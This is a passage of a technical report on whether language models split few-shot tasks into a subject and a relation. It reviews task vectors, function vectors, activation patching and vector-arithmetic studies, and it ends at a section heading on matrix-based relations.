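# Do language models represent a few-shot task as a concept plus a relation?

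## What does it mean to split a few-shot task into a concept and a relation?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task it infers from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the text "France: Paris, Italy: Rome, Japan:", a model continues with "Tokyo", though the prompt doesn't include the word "capital". Each solved example is called a demonstration, and the unanswered input, here "Japan", is called the query. If the demonstrations are "France: euro, India: rupee" instead, the model answers the same query with "yen".

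The right answer to a few-shot prompt depends on a subject, such as France or Japan, and a relation, such as "capital of" or "currency of", that takes the subject to its answer. One hypothesis is that a language model's internal state represents the subject (the "concept") in one part and the relation in another, and that the two parts are separate enough for a researcher to recombine them. If so, combining the Japan part from a prompt about capitals with the currency part from a prompt about France should make the model answer "yen".

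A model could answer all of these prompts correctly without splitting the task into a concept and a relation. Its internal pattern for Japan-with-currency could have nothing in common with its patterns for Japan-with-capital or France-with-currency. Correct answers alone can't show whether the model makes the split, so the evidence has to come from inside the model.

### Where the parts would be

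A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which a stack of layers then revises. The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, write the update at the last token of the prompt as

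h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + MLP_ℓ + Σ_j a_(ℓj)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, MLP_ℓ is the output of a feed-forward network that works on one position at a time, and a_(ℓj) is the output of attention head j in that layer. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones. In the running example, only they can bring information about "Paris" and "Rome" to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

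The residual stream of Llama-3-8B is a vector of 4,096 numbers at each position. A direction is a vector in the space of such vectors, and a subspace is the set of all linear combinations of several directions. If replacing France with Japan always moves the stream along the same few directions, whichever relation the demonstrations show, then those directions span a subspace for subjects.

Researchers use activation patching to find out what a part of the model's internal state does. They replace that part in one run with the same part from another run and see how the output changes. In a simple example from Opiełka and colleagues, a clean prompt pairs hot with cold and big with small, then gives "clean" as the query. A corrupted prompt gives the same query but pairs house with cold and eagle with small, so that no relation connects the pairs. The experimenters copy one attention head's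 average output from clean runs into the corrupted run. If "dirty" becomes more probable, that head's output pushes the model towards the antonym. For the countries, one could run a capitals prompt and a currencies prompt, both with Japan as the query, then copy part of the state from the currencies run into the capitals run and see whether the answer changes from "Tokyo" to "yen".

### The additive formula

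Fix a layer and a token position, say the last one, and write h(s,r) for the residual stream there when the query is subject s and the demonstrations show relation r. One can always write

h(s,r) = m + c_s + k_r + e_(s,r)

where m is the mean over all pairings, c_s is what subject s adds whatever the relation, and k_r is what relation r adds whatever the subject. The last term, e_(s,r), is the interaction term: the part that depends on the particular pairing and is not the sum of separate parts.

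As it stands the formula can't be wrong, because e can absorb anything. The hypothesis is that e is small enough to ignore, at least at some layer and at least as far as the model's answer goes. That is a demanding claim. Forty countries and five relations make 200 pairings, and without e only 44 independent vectors have to account for all of them: the mean, 39 subject parts and 4 relation parts. (The fortieth subject part and the fifth relation part follow from the rest, since the parts average to zero.)

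The formula gives a way to predict a state that nobody has recorded. Let s1 and s2 be France and Japan, and r1 and r2 be capital and currency. Leave out the interaction terms and combine three known states:

h(s2,r1) + h(s1,r2) − h(s1,r1)

= (m + c_s2 + k_r1) + (m + c_s1 + k_r2) − (m + c_s1 + k_r1)

= m + c_s2 + k_r2

France and capital cancel, which leaves an estimate of h(s2,r2), Japan with currency. The experimenter never has to work out m, c or k separately. With only two numbers per state instead of 4,096, the sum looks like this:

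| | capital | currency |
|---|---|---|
| France | (2,1) | (2,4) |
| Japan | (5,1) | predicted (5,4) |

The prediction is (5,1) + (2,4) − (2,1) = (5,4). If the measured state for Japan with currency is also (5,4), the four points form a parallelogram and the parts add up exactly. If the measured state is (6,2), it differs from the prediction by (1,−2). This difference is the interaction, which the separate parts don't account for.

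How to divide that leftover among the four pairings is partly a matter of convention. If France and capital are the baseline, all of (1,−2) is assigned to the pairing of Japan with currency, whereas if the parts average to zero, as above, each pairing gets a quarter of it, two with a plus sign and two with a minus sign. The measurements do fix the combination e_(s2,r2) − e_(s2,r1) − e_(s1,r2) + e_(s1,r1), which is (1,−2) under both conventions.

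The formula assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a trained network represents high-level features as directions in its activation space. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes two tenets from a 2024 note by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Under "composition as addition", the network represents the presence of a feature by adding that feature's vector, and under "intensity as scaling", a stronger or more certain feature gets a longer vector. The split into subject and relation depends almost entirely on composition as addition. It needs only the weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are linear, and not the strong version, that all of them are. Hewitt constructed pairs of vectors whose sum steers a model to a task unrelated to either vector, and thinks researchers should not rely on either tenet.

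### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a model "separates" subject and relation can mean different things. The weakest claim is decodability, which means that an observer can tell from the state h(s,r) which subject and which relation the prompt contained. A stronger claim is that the two lie in different subspaces. Independence is stronger still, and means that changing one part of the state changes how the model treats the subject but not how it treats the relation, or vice versa. The strongest claim is recombination, which means that parts found using some subject-relation pairings also work on other pairings.

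An observer can decode both the subject and the relation from a representation that isn't additive. If the table has (6,2) for Japan with currency, the observer can still read the subject off the first number (2 for France, 5 or 6 for Japan) and the relation off the second (1 for capital, 2 or more for currency). Decoding succeeds on all four pairings, but that measurement differs from the additive prediction by (1,−2).

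Being able to decode information from a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it. The usual decoding tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations, and it can find information that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Invariance* ranked the attention heads of four models in two ways: by how consistently a head's output grouped prompts by relation across three formats (open-ended English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple choice), and by how much patching the head raised the probability of the right answer. The two top-five lists had no head in common in any of the models, and the top-twenty lists shared at most four. Adding the summed output of the consistent heads to the residual stream did steer the models, though with smaller gains. But someone who looked for the relation only where it was easiest to decode would have picked the wrong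 heads for explaining the answers.

Decodability can still correlate with performance. Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer on synthetic tasks and found that it came to encode the tasks as separable representations while its in-context learning improved. The quality of the encoding predicted performance, but more training could improve both even if performance doesn't depend on the encoding.

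One way to test for separate subspaces is to patch one subspace and then patch everything outside it. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, did this in Llama-3-8B with few-shot prompts derived from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. They corrupted the demonstrations, which lowered the model's accuracy. Copying in a subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions from the clean run, less than 2% of the residual stream, recovered 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying in everything outside that subspace recovered none. Replacing the small subspace's coordinates with those from another relation moved the model's predictions towards that relation.

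This is good evidence that the recoverable information about the relation is compact. It provides less evidence about the subject, which could still overlap with the same few dozen dimensions. Tang and colleagues also repeat a known warning that patching a subspace can steer a model without identifying the subspace the model ordinarily uses. The patched directions may affect the output through a pathway that the model doesn't use in a normal run.

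Showing that the concept and the relation are independent requires a patch that changes one and leaves the other alone. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes such a patch in Gemma-2-27B. Its prompts pair a city with the capital of the city's country, or a university with its country's telephone code, and never name the country. The experimenters patched the output of two neighbouring attention heads from a university-and-code prompt into a city-and-capital prompt. When the university was in Canada, for example, the patch pushed the model towards answering Ottawa, transferring the country but not the telephone code. The new country's capital became the top answer more than 40% of the time, having typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands before the patch. That is a large effect for two heads, although another answer still ranked first in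 many trials.

Unlike all of these, recombination needs a pairing held out from the fitting. With enough free directions, a researcher can find a "subject part" and a "relation part" that fit any set of states already used for fitting. A recombination test builds the state for the held-out pairing from parts of other pairings, puts it into the model and checks the model's answer rather than the distance between vectors. If the later layers produce "yen" from both (5,4) and (6,2), the interaction term is real but harmless. If they don't, even a small error in the constructed vector can produce the wrong answer.

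The four claims don't quite form a sequence in which each includes the one before. Suppose that changing France to Japan adds (3,0) to the model's state, and changing capital to currency adds (3,3). The states are then (2,1) for France with capital, (5,1) for Japan with capital, (5,4) for France with currency and (8,4) for Japan with currency. The subject and relation changes add exactly. But suppose an experimenter tries to turn France into Japan in the currency prompt by replacing the first number in (5,4) with the first number from Japan with capital. Nothing changes, because both numbers are 5. Adding the difference (3,0) gives the correct state, (8,4). A failed patch may therefore mean that the subject and relation directions aren't perpendicular, and the parts could still recombine.

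### Which "concept"?

In the hypothesis, "concept" can mean either the individual subject, such as France, or the subject domain, which is the class that a task's subjects belong to, such as countries. The formula fits both meanings, since s can range over countries or over classes of things, but the experiments for each are quite different.

In a few-shot prompt, the query supplies the individual subject, while the demonstrations supply both the relation and the domain. A test that compares subjects such as France and Japan therefore uses the model's state after it has read the query. A test that compares domains can use the state after the model has read only the demonstrations. For example, researchers might combine two domains, animals and colours, with two relations, translation into French and into Spanish. They would record the states for three of the four combinations and use them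 to predict the fourth.

Many domains and relations can't be combined; animals, for example, don't have currencies. This is a problem for the domain reading, but mostly not for the individual reading. If each relation in an experiment occurs with only one domain, no measurement can separate the two parts, because adding any vector to the "countries" part and subtracting it from the part for each relation used with countries, such as "capital of", leaves every sum unchanged. Such an experiment may find a good representation of "country to capital" without showing whether it consists of two parts.

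In a third use, "concept" means what this report calls the relation. Two papers can therefore both report that models "represent concepts" as directions when one means the concept and the other means the relation. Opiełka and colleagues study "relational concepts" such as antonym and translation, and the "concept subspace" of Tang and colleagues holds relations. The "task concept" is also the relation in Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts*. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* applies the word to both parts of the task, the hidden country and the kind of answer. Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use the relation to find the concept. They get a concept's direction by inverting a linear model of the relation between subject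 and object.

### Who holds which part of the hypothesis

No paper or post seems to say in these words that few-shot tasks consist of a concept and a relation that one can recombine, but several research groups have each described part of this hypothesis.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) come closest to the formula itself in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They find that the residual stream approaches the sum of a global mean, a task vector and a vector for the current token, which they call a form of the linear representation hypothesis. They also measured the interaction between task and token by splitting the variance of the states into shares for the task, the token and their interaction. They trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sequences, with three tasks of each kind. For rolls of loaded dice, the interaction share was at most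 0.013 at any layer. For linear regression, it was below 0.001 in the earlier layers they report and 0.117 in the last of them. For Markov chains, in which a hidden table makes each symbol's probabilities depend on the previous symbol, it rose from below 0.001 in the first layer to 0.512 in the last.

The differences make sense given what each task requires. The next roll of a loaded die doesn't depend on the current roll, so the prediction doesn't require combining task and token. In a Markov chain, the prediction depends on the two jointly, and the state has to reflect that by the last layer. Capitals and currencies might be an easier case. Suppose "yen" gets one point of support from the Japan part and one from the currency part, while "Tokyo" gets one point from Japan alone and "euro" gets one from currency alone. "Yen" then scores highest, two points to one, without any interaction.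 Large models may not do it this way, but addition could in principle be enough for looking up facts, and there is no reason to expect the interaction to be the same size for all tasks and layers.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, come closest to the recombination estimate in full-sized models. Their prompts contain explicit relationships ("Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol"). Their "parallelogram hypothesis" is that the model's state at a name's position is the sum of one part for the name and another for its role in the structure. To test this, they recorded the states for the same name in two prompts that gave it different roles, then subtracted one state from the other. This should cancel the name and leave a vector for the change of role. They added this vector to one person's state in a prompt with different names and subtracted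 it from another person's, and the models answered as if those two people had exchanged roles. They found similar results in most cases across 11 open-weight models and 14 kinds of relational problem.

Since the names were new, this is true recombination, and the arithmetic is the same as in the France and Japan table. But the models read the relationships in the prompt instead of inferring them from demonstrations. Models also have little stored knowledge about a name like Alice but a great deal about France, and the relation has to select from that knowledge.

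*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports a related layout, again for facts stated in the prompt. In Llama3-8B-Instruct, the activations for attributes form a grid, with one direction for the entity an attribute belongs to and another for the relation. Positions on the grid follow the order in which the text introduces entities and relations, so the coordinates represent "second entity, first relation" rather than "France" or "capital". The method searches for directions that predict these positions, so the grid is primarily evidence that they can be decoded from the activations.

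In *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, Kang, Wu and Lu (2026) built weighted mixtures of function vectors, which represent known relations and come from the outputs of a few attention heads. Inserting these mixtures into models markedly improved their performance on difficult analogy problems. This supports the idea that relations have parts that can be combined, but it doesn't address whether models represent a relation separately from its subject.

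Other researchers decompose task and function vectors differently. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (2026) divides a task vector into a component for recognising a task the model already has, a component for learning the mapping from the demonstrations, and a residual. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) approximate a function vector by a weighted sum with one term for each demonstration. Neither result counts for or against a split into subject and relation, because the same vector can be written as a sum in many ways.

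*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) gives the most direct reason to expect a sizeable interaction term. It uses "concept" to mean a single word. Hu, Niu and Varma put about 1,000 words into templates such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of" followed by the word, and measured how each word's state moved from its position in a neutral template. Different words moved by different vectors, whereas they would all have moved by the same vector if the effects of word and context were additive. The leading principal component explained only about 7% to 15% of the variance in these movements.

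That figure is weaker evidence against additivity than it sounds, because the usual calculation of principal components first subtracts the average movement, which is what an additive context part would produce. Hu and colleagues also report how widely the movements spread around their average direction. Their numbers work out to a typical angle of 38 to 50 degrees, whereas movements in random directions would give about 90. So the words share a substantial shift, but each word also has a substantial shift of its own. The templates are instructions without demonstrations, and few-shot tasks may behave differently. Still, the word-specific part was not just noise, since the movements of concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than those of abstract words in all four models for which the paper lists the correlations. Averaging over more prompts won't by itself remove an error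 with that kind of pattern.

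## How does a model turn a few examples into a task vector?

In 2023 two research groups independently found that a model condenses the demonstrations in a prompt into something close to a single vector. If an experimenter adds that vector to the model's activations on a prompt without demonstrations, the model will usually still do the task. If models split a task into subject and relation, this vector is the obvious place to look for the relation, because it works on queries that weren't in the prompt it came from. It is less clear whether the vector holds only the relation.

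### Overwriting the state at the separator

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model should continue with "Yellow". They proposed that the model works in two stages. The early layers compute a vector θ from the demonstrations, and the later layers apply the rule that θ describes to the query. An ordinary run can't confirm this, because the early layers can already see the query and the later layers can still see the demonstrations. Their procedure closes both routes:

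1. Replace the real query with a dummy, such as "Plum", and run the model on the demonstrations plus the dummy.
2. Record the hidden state at the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector θ.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, and overwrite the arrow's state at layer L with θ.
4. Let the remaining layers finish and see whether the answer is "Yellow".

They chose the layer L by testing different layers on a development set. The best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in all seven models. The models came from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families and had 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, so they are small and old by current standards. The 18 tasks covered letters, translation, grammar and facts, and every answer was a single token.

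The models got only 10% to 20% of answers right without demonstrations. With the task vector instead, they kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. When naming a country's capital, LLaMA 13B scored 86% with demonstrations, 84% with the vector and 17% with neither. The vector worked much less well on some tasks. For example, Pythia 2.8B scored 76% with demonstrations but 26% with the vector when translating English to Spanish.

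In one task, the model is given a short list of letters and has to return the last one. LLaMA 7B did this 3% of the time without demonstrations and 100% of the time with the task vector. The vector must have determined what the later layers did with the query, because making a fixed set of answers more likely wouldn't work when the right answer could be any letter.

Hendel and colleagues also left the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and overwrote the arrow with the vector of another task that takes the same kind of input. With past-tense demonstrations and a gerund vector, the model gave the correct gerund 95% of the time. Both tasks are about verbs, so the experiment changes the relation but not the domain. In another pair, the demonstrations showed the last letter of a list and the vector came from the first-letter task. The model returned the first letter 78% of the time. This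 is weaker evidence, because LLaMA 7B returns the first letter 87% of the time with no demonstrations.

The choice of dummy query made little difference. When 50 vectors per task were computed from different demonstrations and dummy queries, vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks. So at this layer the state at the arrow seems to contain little about the subject. The later layers must get "Corn" from its own position in the prompt. Subject and relation are therefore at least partly separate, in the simple sense that they sit at different tokens.

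### Summing the outputs of a few heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, wanted to know which components carry the task to the last token. They ran a model on many prompts for a task, kept the prompts where it ranked the right answer first, and averaged each attention head's output at the last token. Then they patched one head's average at a time into prompts with shuffled answers, as in the earlier example with "hot" and "cold". The head's causal effect is

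P(right answer, with the head's average put in) − P(right answer, without it)

where both probabilities come from the shuffled prompt. They averaged this effect over all tasks and took the heads with the largest values: 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for task t is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

v_t = Σ ā_(ℓj)

To use it, they added v_t to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way up the layers. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, among them antonyms, country to capital and English to French:

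| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The test included only queries that the model answers correctly after ten demonstrations, so the vector recovered 57.5% of those correct answers. On 34 other tasks, accuracy with the vectors and no demonstrations was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

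Todd and colleagues also tried adding the average of the whole hidden state, which gave only 9.5% in GPT-J without demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues got good results from whole hidden states in the same model, but they overwrote the state at the arrow instead of adding to it. Adding a whole state to an existing one doubles what all prompts have in common, the m of the additive formula, and this may disrupt the later layers. The two groups also chose their layers differently.

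The selected heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, "Paris" and "Rome", and less to "France" and "Italy". This may be because earlier layers have already compared Paris with France and stored the result at the position of "Paris", where the heads read it. Or the heads may mainly transmit the information that the answers so far have been capital cities.

### What averaging cancels and what it keeps

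Both readings are possible partly because of how the vector is built. In the notation of the previous section, the state for subject s and relation r is m + c_s + k_r + e_(s,r). Take countries as the subjects and split each subject part in two, c_s = d + u_s. Here d is what all countries share and u_s is what sets one country apart from the others, so the u_s average to zero. Averaging the state over many countries then gives

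m + d + k_r + (the average of e_(s,r) over countries)

The parts specific to France, Japan and the other countries cancel, but the domain part d remains because every prompt in the average contained it. If an experiment uses only countries, the equation can absorb d into m, but d is still in the vector. The last term is this relation's effect on countries in general, and averaging over countries cannot separate it from k_r. The same algebra holds for head outputs, so it applies to function vectors too.

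In the two-number table of countries, the capital states average (3.5,1) and the additive currency states average (3.5,4). Subtracting the first average from the second leaves (0,3), which reflects only the change of relation because both tasks are about countries. Suppose the average for "past tense of" is (9,6). It differs from the capital average by (5.5,5), but we can't tell from those numbers how much of the difference comes from replacing countries with verbs and how much comes from the new relation.

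Most comparisons between task vectors are of this second kind. For instance, Hendel and colleagues found that vectors for tasks of the same category lie near each other, with grammar tasks in one region and translation tasks in another. Either similar relations or similar words would produce that pattern. Their gerund experiment avoids this problem because both tasks take present-tense verbs as input. Comparing location to continent with location to religion would also avoid it.

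### Is the vector more than a list of likely answers?

A model turns its last hidden state into a probability for each word in its vocabulary, and an experimenter can apply the same step to any vector. Todd and colleagues did this with their function vectors. The country-to-capital vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid" as its top five words, and the past-tense vector gave past-tense verbs. The antonym vector gave words about opposition, such as "counterpart" and "negate", and the English-to-French vector gave mostly nonsense.

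Perhaps the capital vector only raises the probability of capital cities, and the model picks the right one because "Japan" is in the prompt. To test this, Todd and colleagues built a substitute for each function vector by searching for a new vector that decodes to the same probabilities for the 100 most probable words. They built a second substitute that matches the probabilities across the full vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If a function vector is just a list of likely answers, the substitutes should work as well as the original.

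| Task | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Present to past | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words are useless for antonyms, capitalisation and French, as one would expect when the answer can be almost any word. But for country to capital, the substitute keeps about 70% of the original vector's accuracy. Much of the vector's effect on this task, which the hypothesis uses as its standard example, might therefore come from signalling that a capital city comes next. The substitute's accuracy is a rough estimate (58.1%, give or take 18.5 points), and the original still does better.

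The last column is harder to interpret. If a vector of a few thousand numbers reproduced all 50,000 of the original vector's probabilities exactly, it would have to be nearly the same vector, apart from its length. The substitutes match those probabilities closely but not exactly, yet some of them lose most of their effect. This shows that the later layers are sensitive to parts of the vector that barely affect the decoded words.

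A task vector for "capital of" could encode that the answer is a capital city without encoding the relation between a country and its capital. The kind of answer is therefore a third thing the vector might represent, besides domain and relation. In a task like "capital of", the kind of answer always changes along with the relation, so the two are hard to separate. The last-letter task avoids this problem because it has the same possible answers as the first-letter task.

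### How the demonstrations add up

A function vector in the original sense is an average over many prompts, but a model answering a question has only one prompt to work with. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectured that the task vector in a single prompt is a linear combination of the demonstrations before it. Wang and colleagues measured something very close to this in six Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. They took the summed output of the function-vector heads for a single prompt. Then they blocked attention so that the last token could see only one demonstration and the query, and recorded the heads' output again. Repeating this for each demonstration gave vectors v_1 to v_n, and they fitted

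v ≈ w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + … + w_n v_n

An attention head's output is by construction a weighted sum over tokens, so some additivity is expected. But the attention weights depend on the whole prompt and could have changed completely when most of the demonstrations were hidden. Wang and colleagues also made the fit harder by using one set of weights for all prompts of a task, so the second demonstration, for example, always had the same weight regardless of its content.

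In Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructed vector had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 to the real vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. In a causal test, adding the reconstruction to prompts without demonstrations recovered most of the accuracy that the real vector gave. With 20 demonstrations, on two tasks and two models, the cosine similarity was between 0.846 and 0.965, and the reconstruction gave between 82% and 112% of the real vector's accuracy.

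A control experiment in the appendix is more relevant here than the headline fit. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt a prompt's vector from demonstrations belonging to other prompts for the same task, the cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85. It fell to nearly zero when they scrambled the directions of the single-demonstration vectors. So "France: Paris" and "Italy: Rome" make mostly the same contribution to the vector. The additive formula predicts this if the heads mostly pass on m, d and k_r, but the result doesn't separate the three, since every demonstration of a task shares all of them.

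The model gives clear demonstrations more weight than ambiguous ones. In some of the prompts, most of the examples were ambiguous. For instance, "let: let" could illustrate the past tense or plain copying, while "make: made" rules out copying. When only the second and fourth of five demonstrations were clear, the fitted weights in Gemma 2 2B were 0.21, 0.39, 0.07, 0.50 and −0.01. The model identifies the clear examples largely through attention from later demonstrations to earlier ones. In ten-example prompts with three clear examples, those three got 32% of the heads' attention when demonstrations couldn't attend to each other, hardly more than an equal share, and 61% in the intact model.

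If the model works out the relation separately from the subject, changing the query should leave the task representation unchanged. Results from Wang and colleagues roughly fit this prediction. They replaced either the query or the demonstrations and used the result to compute where the last token attends. On most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the query reduced the total attention to the demonstrations, while replacing the demonstrations changed how the heads distributed attention among them. The accuracy of the function vector also depended much more on the demonstrations than on the query.

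Capitalisation was an exception, and so was country to capital, one of the unambiguous tasks. There, replacing the query was the change that more reliably reduced attention to the demonstrations and damaged the vector. The model seems to use the fact that the query is a country when attending to the demonstrations. The query's domain therefore helps to form the vector, though the finished vector needn't describe Japan in particular.

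### Where in the prompt the vector appears

*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) found that the task vector does not build up gradually as Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters read more examples. Each example had a question line starting with "Q:" and an answer line starting with "A:". These format tokens are the same in every task, so any difference between tasks at those positions must come from the context.

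Li and colleagues ran two tests at each format token. The first copied the token's state into the matching token of a prompt without demonstrations, to see whether the model would then do the task. For most tasks this worked only at the colon just before the answer, and accuracy at the other tokens was close to zero. The second test trained a linear classifier to tell from the token's state which of 14 tasks the prompt contained. After the first complete example, the classifier was almost perfectly accurate at all the format tokens. The model therefore holds information about the task throughout the prompt, but a form that can make it do the task in another prompt appears mainly just before an answer. They call this form "just-in-time".

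More demonstrations improved the vector at that last colon in 12 of the 14 tasks. The two exceptions were counting tasks, such as giving the number of colours in a list of three words. The model got better at counting with more demonstrations, but the copied vector recovered less than half of the model's accuracy.

The persistent representation probably includes the relation as well as the domain ("this prompt is about countries"), so the persistent and just-in-time representations probably don't correspond to the hypothesis's domain and relation. Because a classifier could tell country to capital from English to French by the vocabulary alone, Li and colleagues tested nine tasks on lists of words from a shared vocabulary, such as choosing the first word or reversing the list. Classification stayed accurate. The lists and answers differ in length, but length alone could identify only about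 five tasks in nine, because choosing the first, the middle and the last of five words look the same by that measure.

The two forms partly overlap in activation space. A classifier trained on the other format tokens identified the simple tasks perfectly at the answer colon, where the working vector appears, and the list tasks 75% to 80% of the time. The state at the colon after "Q" also had some effect when the experimenters copied it to the answer colon instead of to its own position. So when a task representation seems to be missing, it may sometimes be present at a position where the later layers don't use it.

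A sharper test would classify domain and relation separately at each token, which requires tasks that combine the same few domains with the same few relations. Li and colleagues include four similar tasks. In two, the model picks the colour or the fruit out of a list, and in the other two it gives the position of the colour or the fruit. But their classifiers predict only which task it is, so they can't show whether "colour" has the same direction in both pairs.

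### Breaking the vector into sparse features

Researchers can train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find the parts instead of choosing them beforehand. It learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers call these directions features and work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most.

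Autoencoders don't reconstruct task vectors well. In Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the reconstruction of an antonym vector keeps part of the original's effect, while the reconstruction of an English-to-Spanish vector keeps almost none. These effects are measured by the loss, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the right answers, so they don't convert to a simple percentage. One likely reason for the poor reconstruction is that autoencoders are trained on ordinary activations, whereas a task vector is an average over many prompts.

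Researchers can restore the effect by starting from the reconstruction and adjusting the feature weights until the model does the task well, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. This leaves about 10 features instead of about 100, and they match or beat the original vector. But the weights are chosen because they make the model succeed, so the earlier warning about patched subspaces also applies.

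Many of the surviving features are interpretable, and they tend to represent what should come next rather than a mapping from one word to another. One feature that matters for the present-to-past-tense task is active wherever a past-tense verb is about to appear, whether or not the text has given the present tense. A related feature for the country-to-capital task responds to capital cities even in texts that mention no country. For translation from English, one feature covers translation into foreign languages in general, and others that respond to foreign text may specify the language. If so, the relation "French for" has two parts, translation into a foreign language and French, and neither is the domain of English words.

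## How does a model apply a relation to a subject?

A task vector for "currency of" doesn't contain the answer "yen". The later layers still have to combine the relation with Japan, and researchers have proposed three ways in which they might do it. The model might add a relation vector to the subject's vector. It might multiply the subject's vector by a matrix that depends on the relation. Or the subject and the relation might each add points to the answers they fit, so that the answer that fits both gets the highest total. If s is the subject's vector and o is the vector that the model decodes into an answer, the proposals for a relation r are:

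- o = s + v_r
- o = W_r s + b_r
- score of an answer = points from s + points from r

All of these keep the subject and the relation apart until the moment of combination, but they can't all do the same tasks.

### Adding a relation vector

The idea of applying a relation by adding a vector comes from word2vec, a 2013 method that gives every word a single fixed vector. Its inventors reported that subtracting "man" from "woman" gives about the same vector as subtracting "king" from "queen". If capitals work this way too, Warsaw − Poland is a "capital of" vector, and adding it to China should give Beijing.

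Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, looked for this kind of addition in models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters. They showed a model one solved question about a capital, asked for the capital of Poland, and applied the model's decoding step to the last token's vector after every layer. In GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, the most probable word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onwards. So the subject first reached the last token, and then layer 19 turned it into the answer. The change came from the output of that layer's feed-forward network, which the model adds to the residual stream.

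If this output is a general "capital of" vector, it should work for other countries and in other texts. Merullo and colleagues recorded it from one prompt and substituted it for the feed-forward outputs of layers 18 to 23 while the model processed a meaningless text, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". Without the vector, the model tends to continue with "China". With it, the right capital became the top word for 21.3% of countries, and its average rank improved from about tenth to about third. A vector for capitalising words produced the right word in 53.5% of cases, and one for forming the past tense did so in 7.8%.

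These percentages are low, but the text gave no hint of the task and each vector came from a single prompt. On plain questions about capitals without a solved example, the vector raised accuracy from 5.6% to 33.0%, partly by making the model give the city instead of starting a full sentence. For 37% of countries in the meaningless texts, the vector had no real effect, and it sometimes led to the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. In GPT-J, the capitalisation vector also worked well, but the other two had weaker effects.

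Addition works less well when several subjects share an answer. If Mexico + v = Spanish and Argentina + v = Spanish, then subtracting v from both equations gives Mexico = Argentina. A real model doesn't need exact equality, since "Spanish" only has to score highest, but the differences between the two countries must then have little effect on the scores. GPT2-Medium named a country's language correctly 71.2% of the time after one example, yet the country never ranked first on the way to the answer. The model presumably finds these answers in another way. Merullo and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is used only for one-to-one relations, but plurals showed the pattern only some of the time, even though each noun in their data has one plural.

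Addition may also fail because a word's vector contains so much besides its meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) gives the example of "boat", for which a model might encode both that boats float and that the word starts with "b" and looks like "coat". The paper proposes that word2vec-style addition works only inside a subspace for meaning. For surface tasks, such as finding a word's first letter, addition was much more accurate with the help of token induction heads (attention heads that copy earlier text token by token) than with raw hidden states. So addition that fails on whole vectors may still work on a suitable part of them.

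A model also doesn't need this step when it can copy the answer from the prompt. Merullo and colleagues gave BLOOM, their largest model, two versions of a task about the colours of objects in a list. In one version the answer was the colour word as it appeared in the list, and in the other the model had to capitalise it. Removing 24 feed-forward networks reduced accuracy by 17% in the copying version and by 73%, to 1%, in the capitalising version.

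### Multiplying the subject by a matrix

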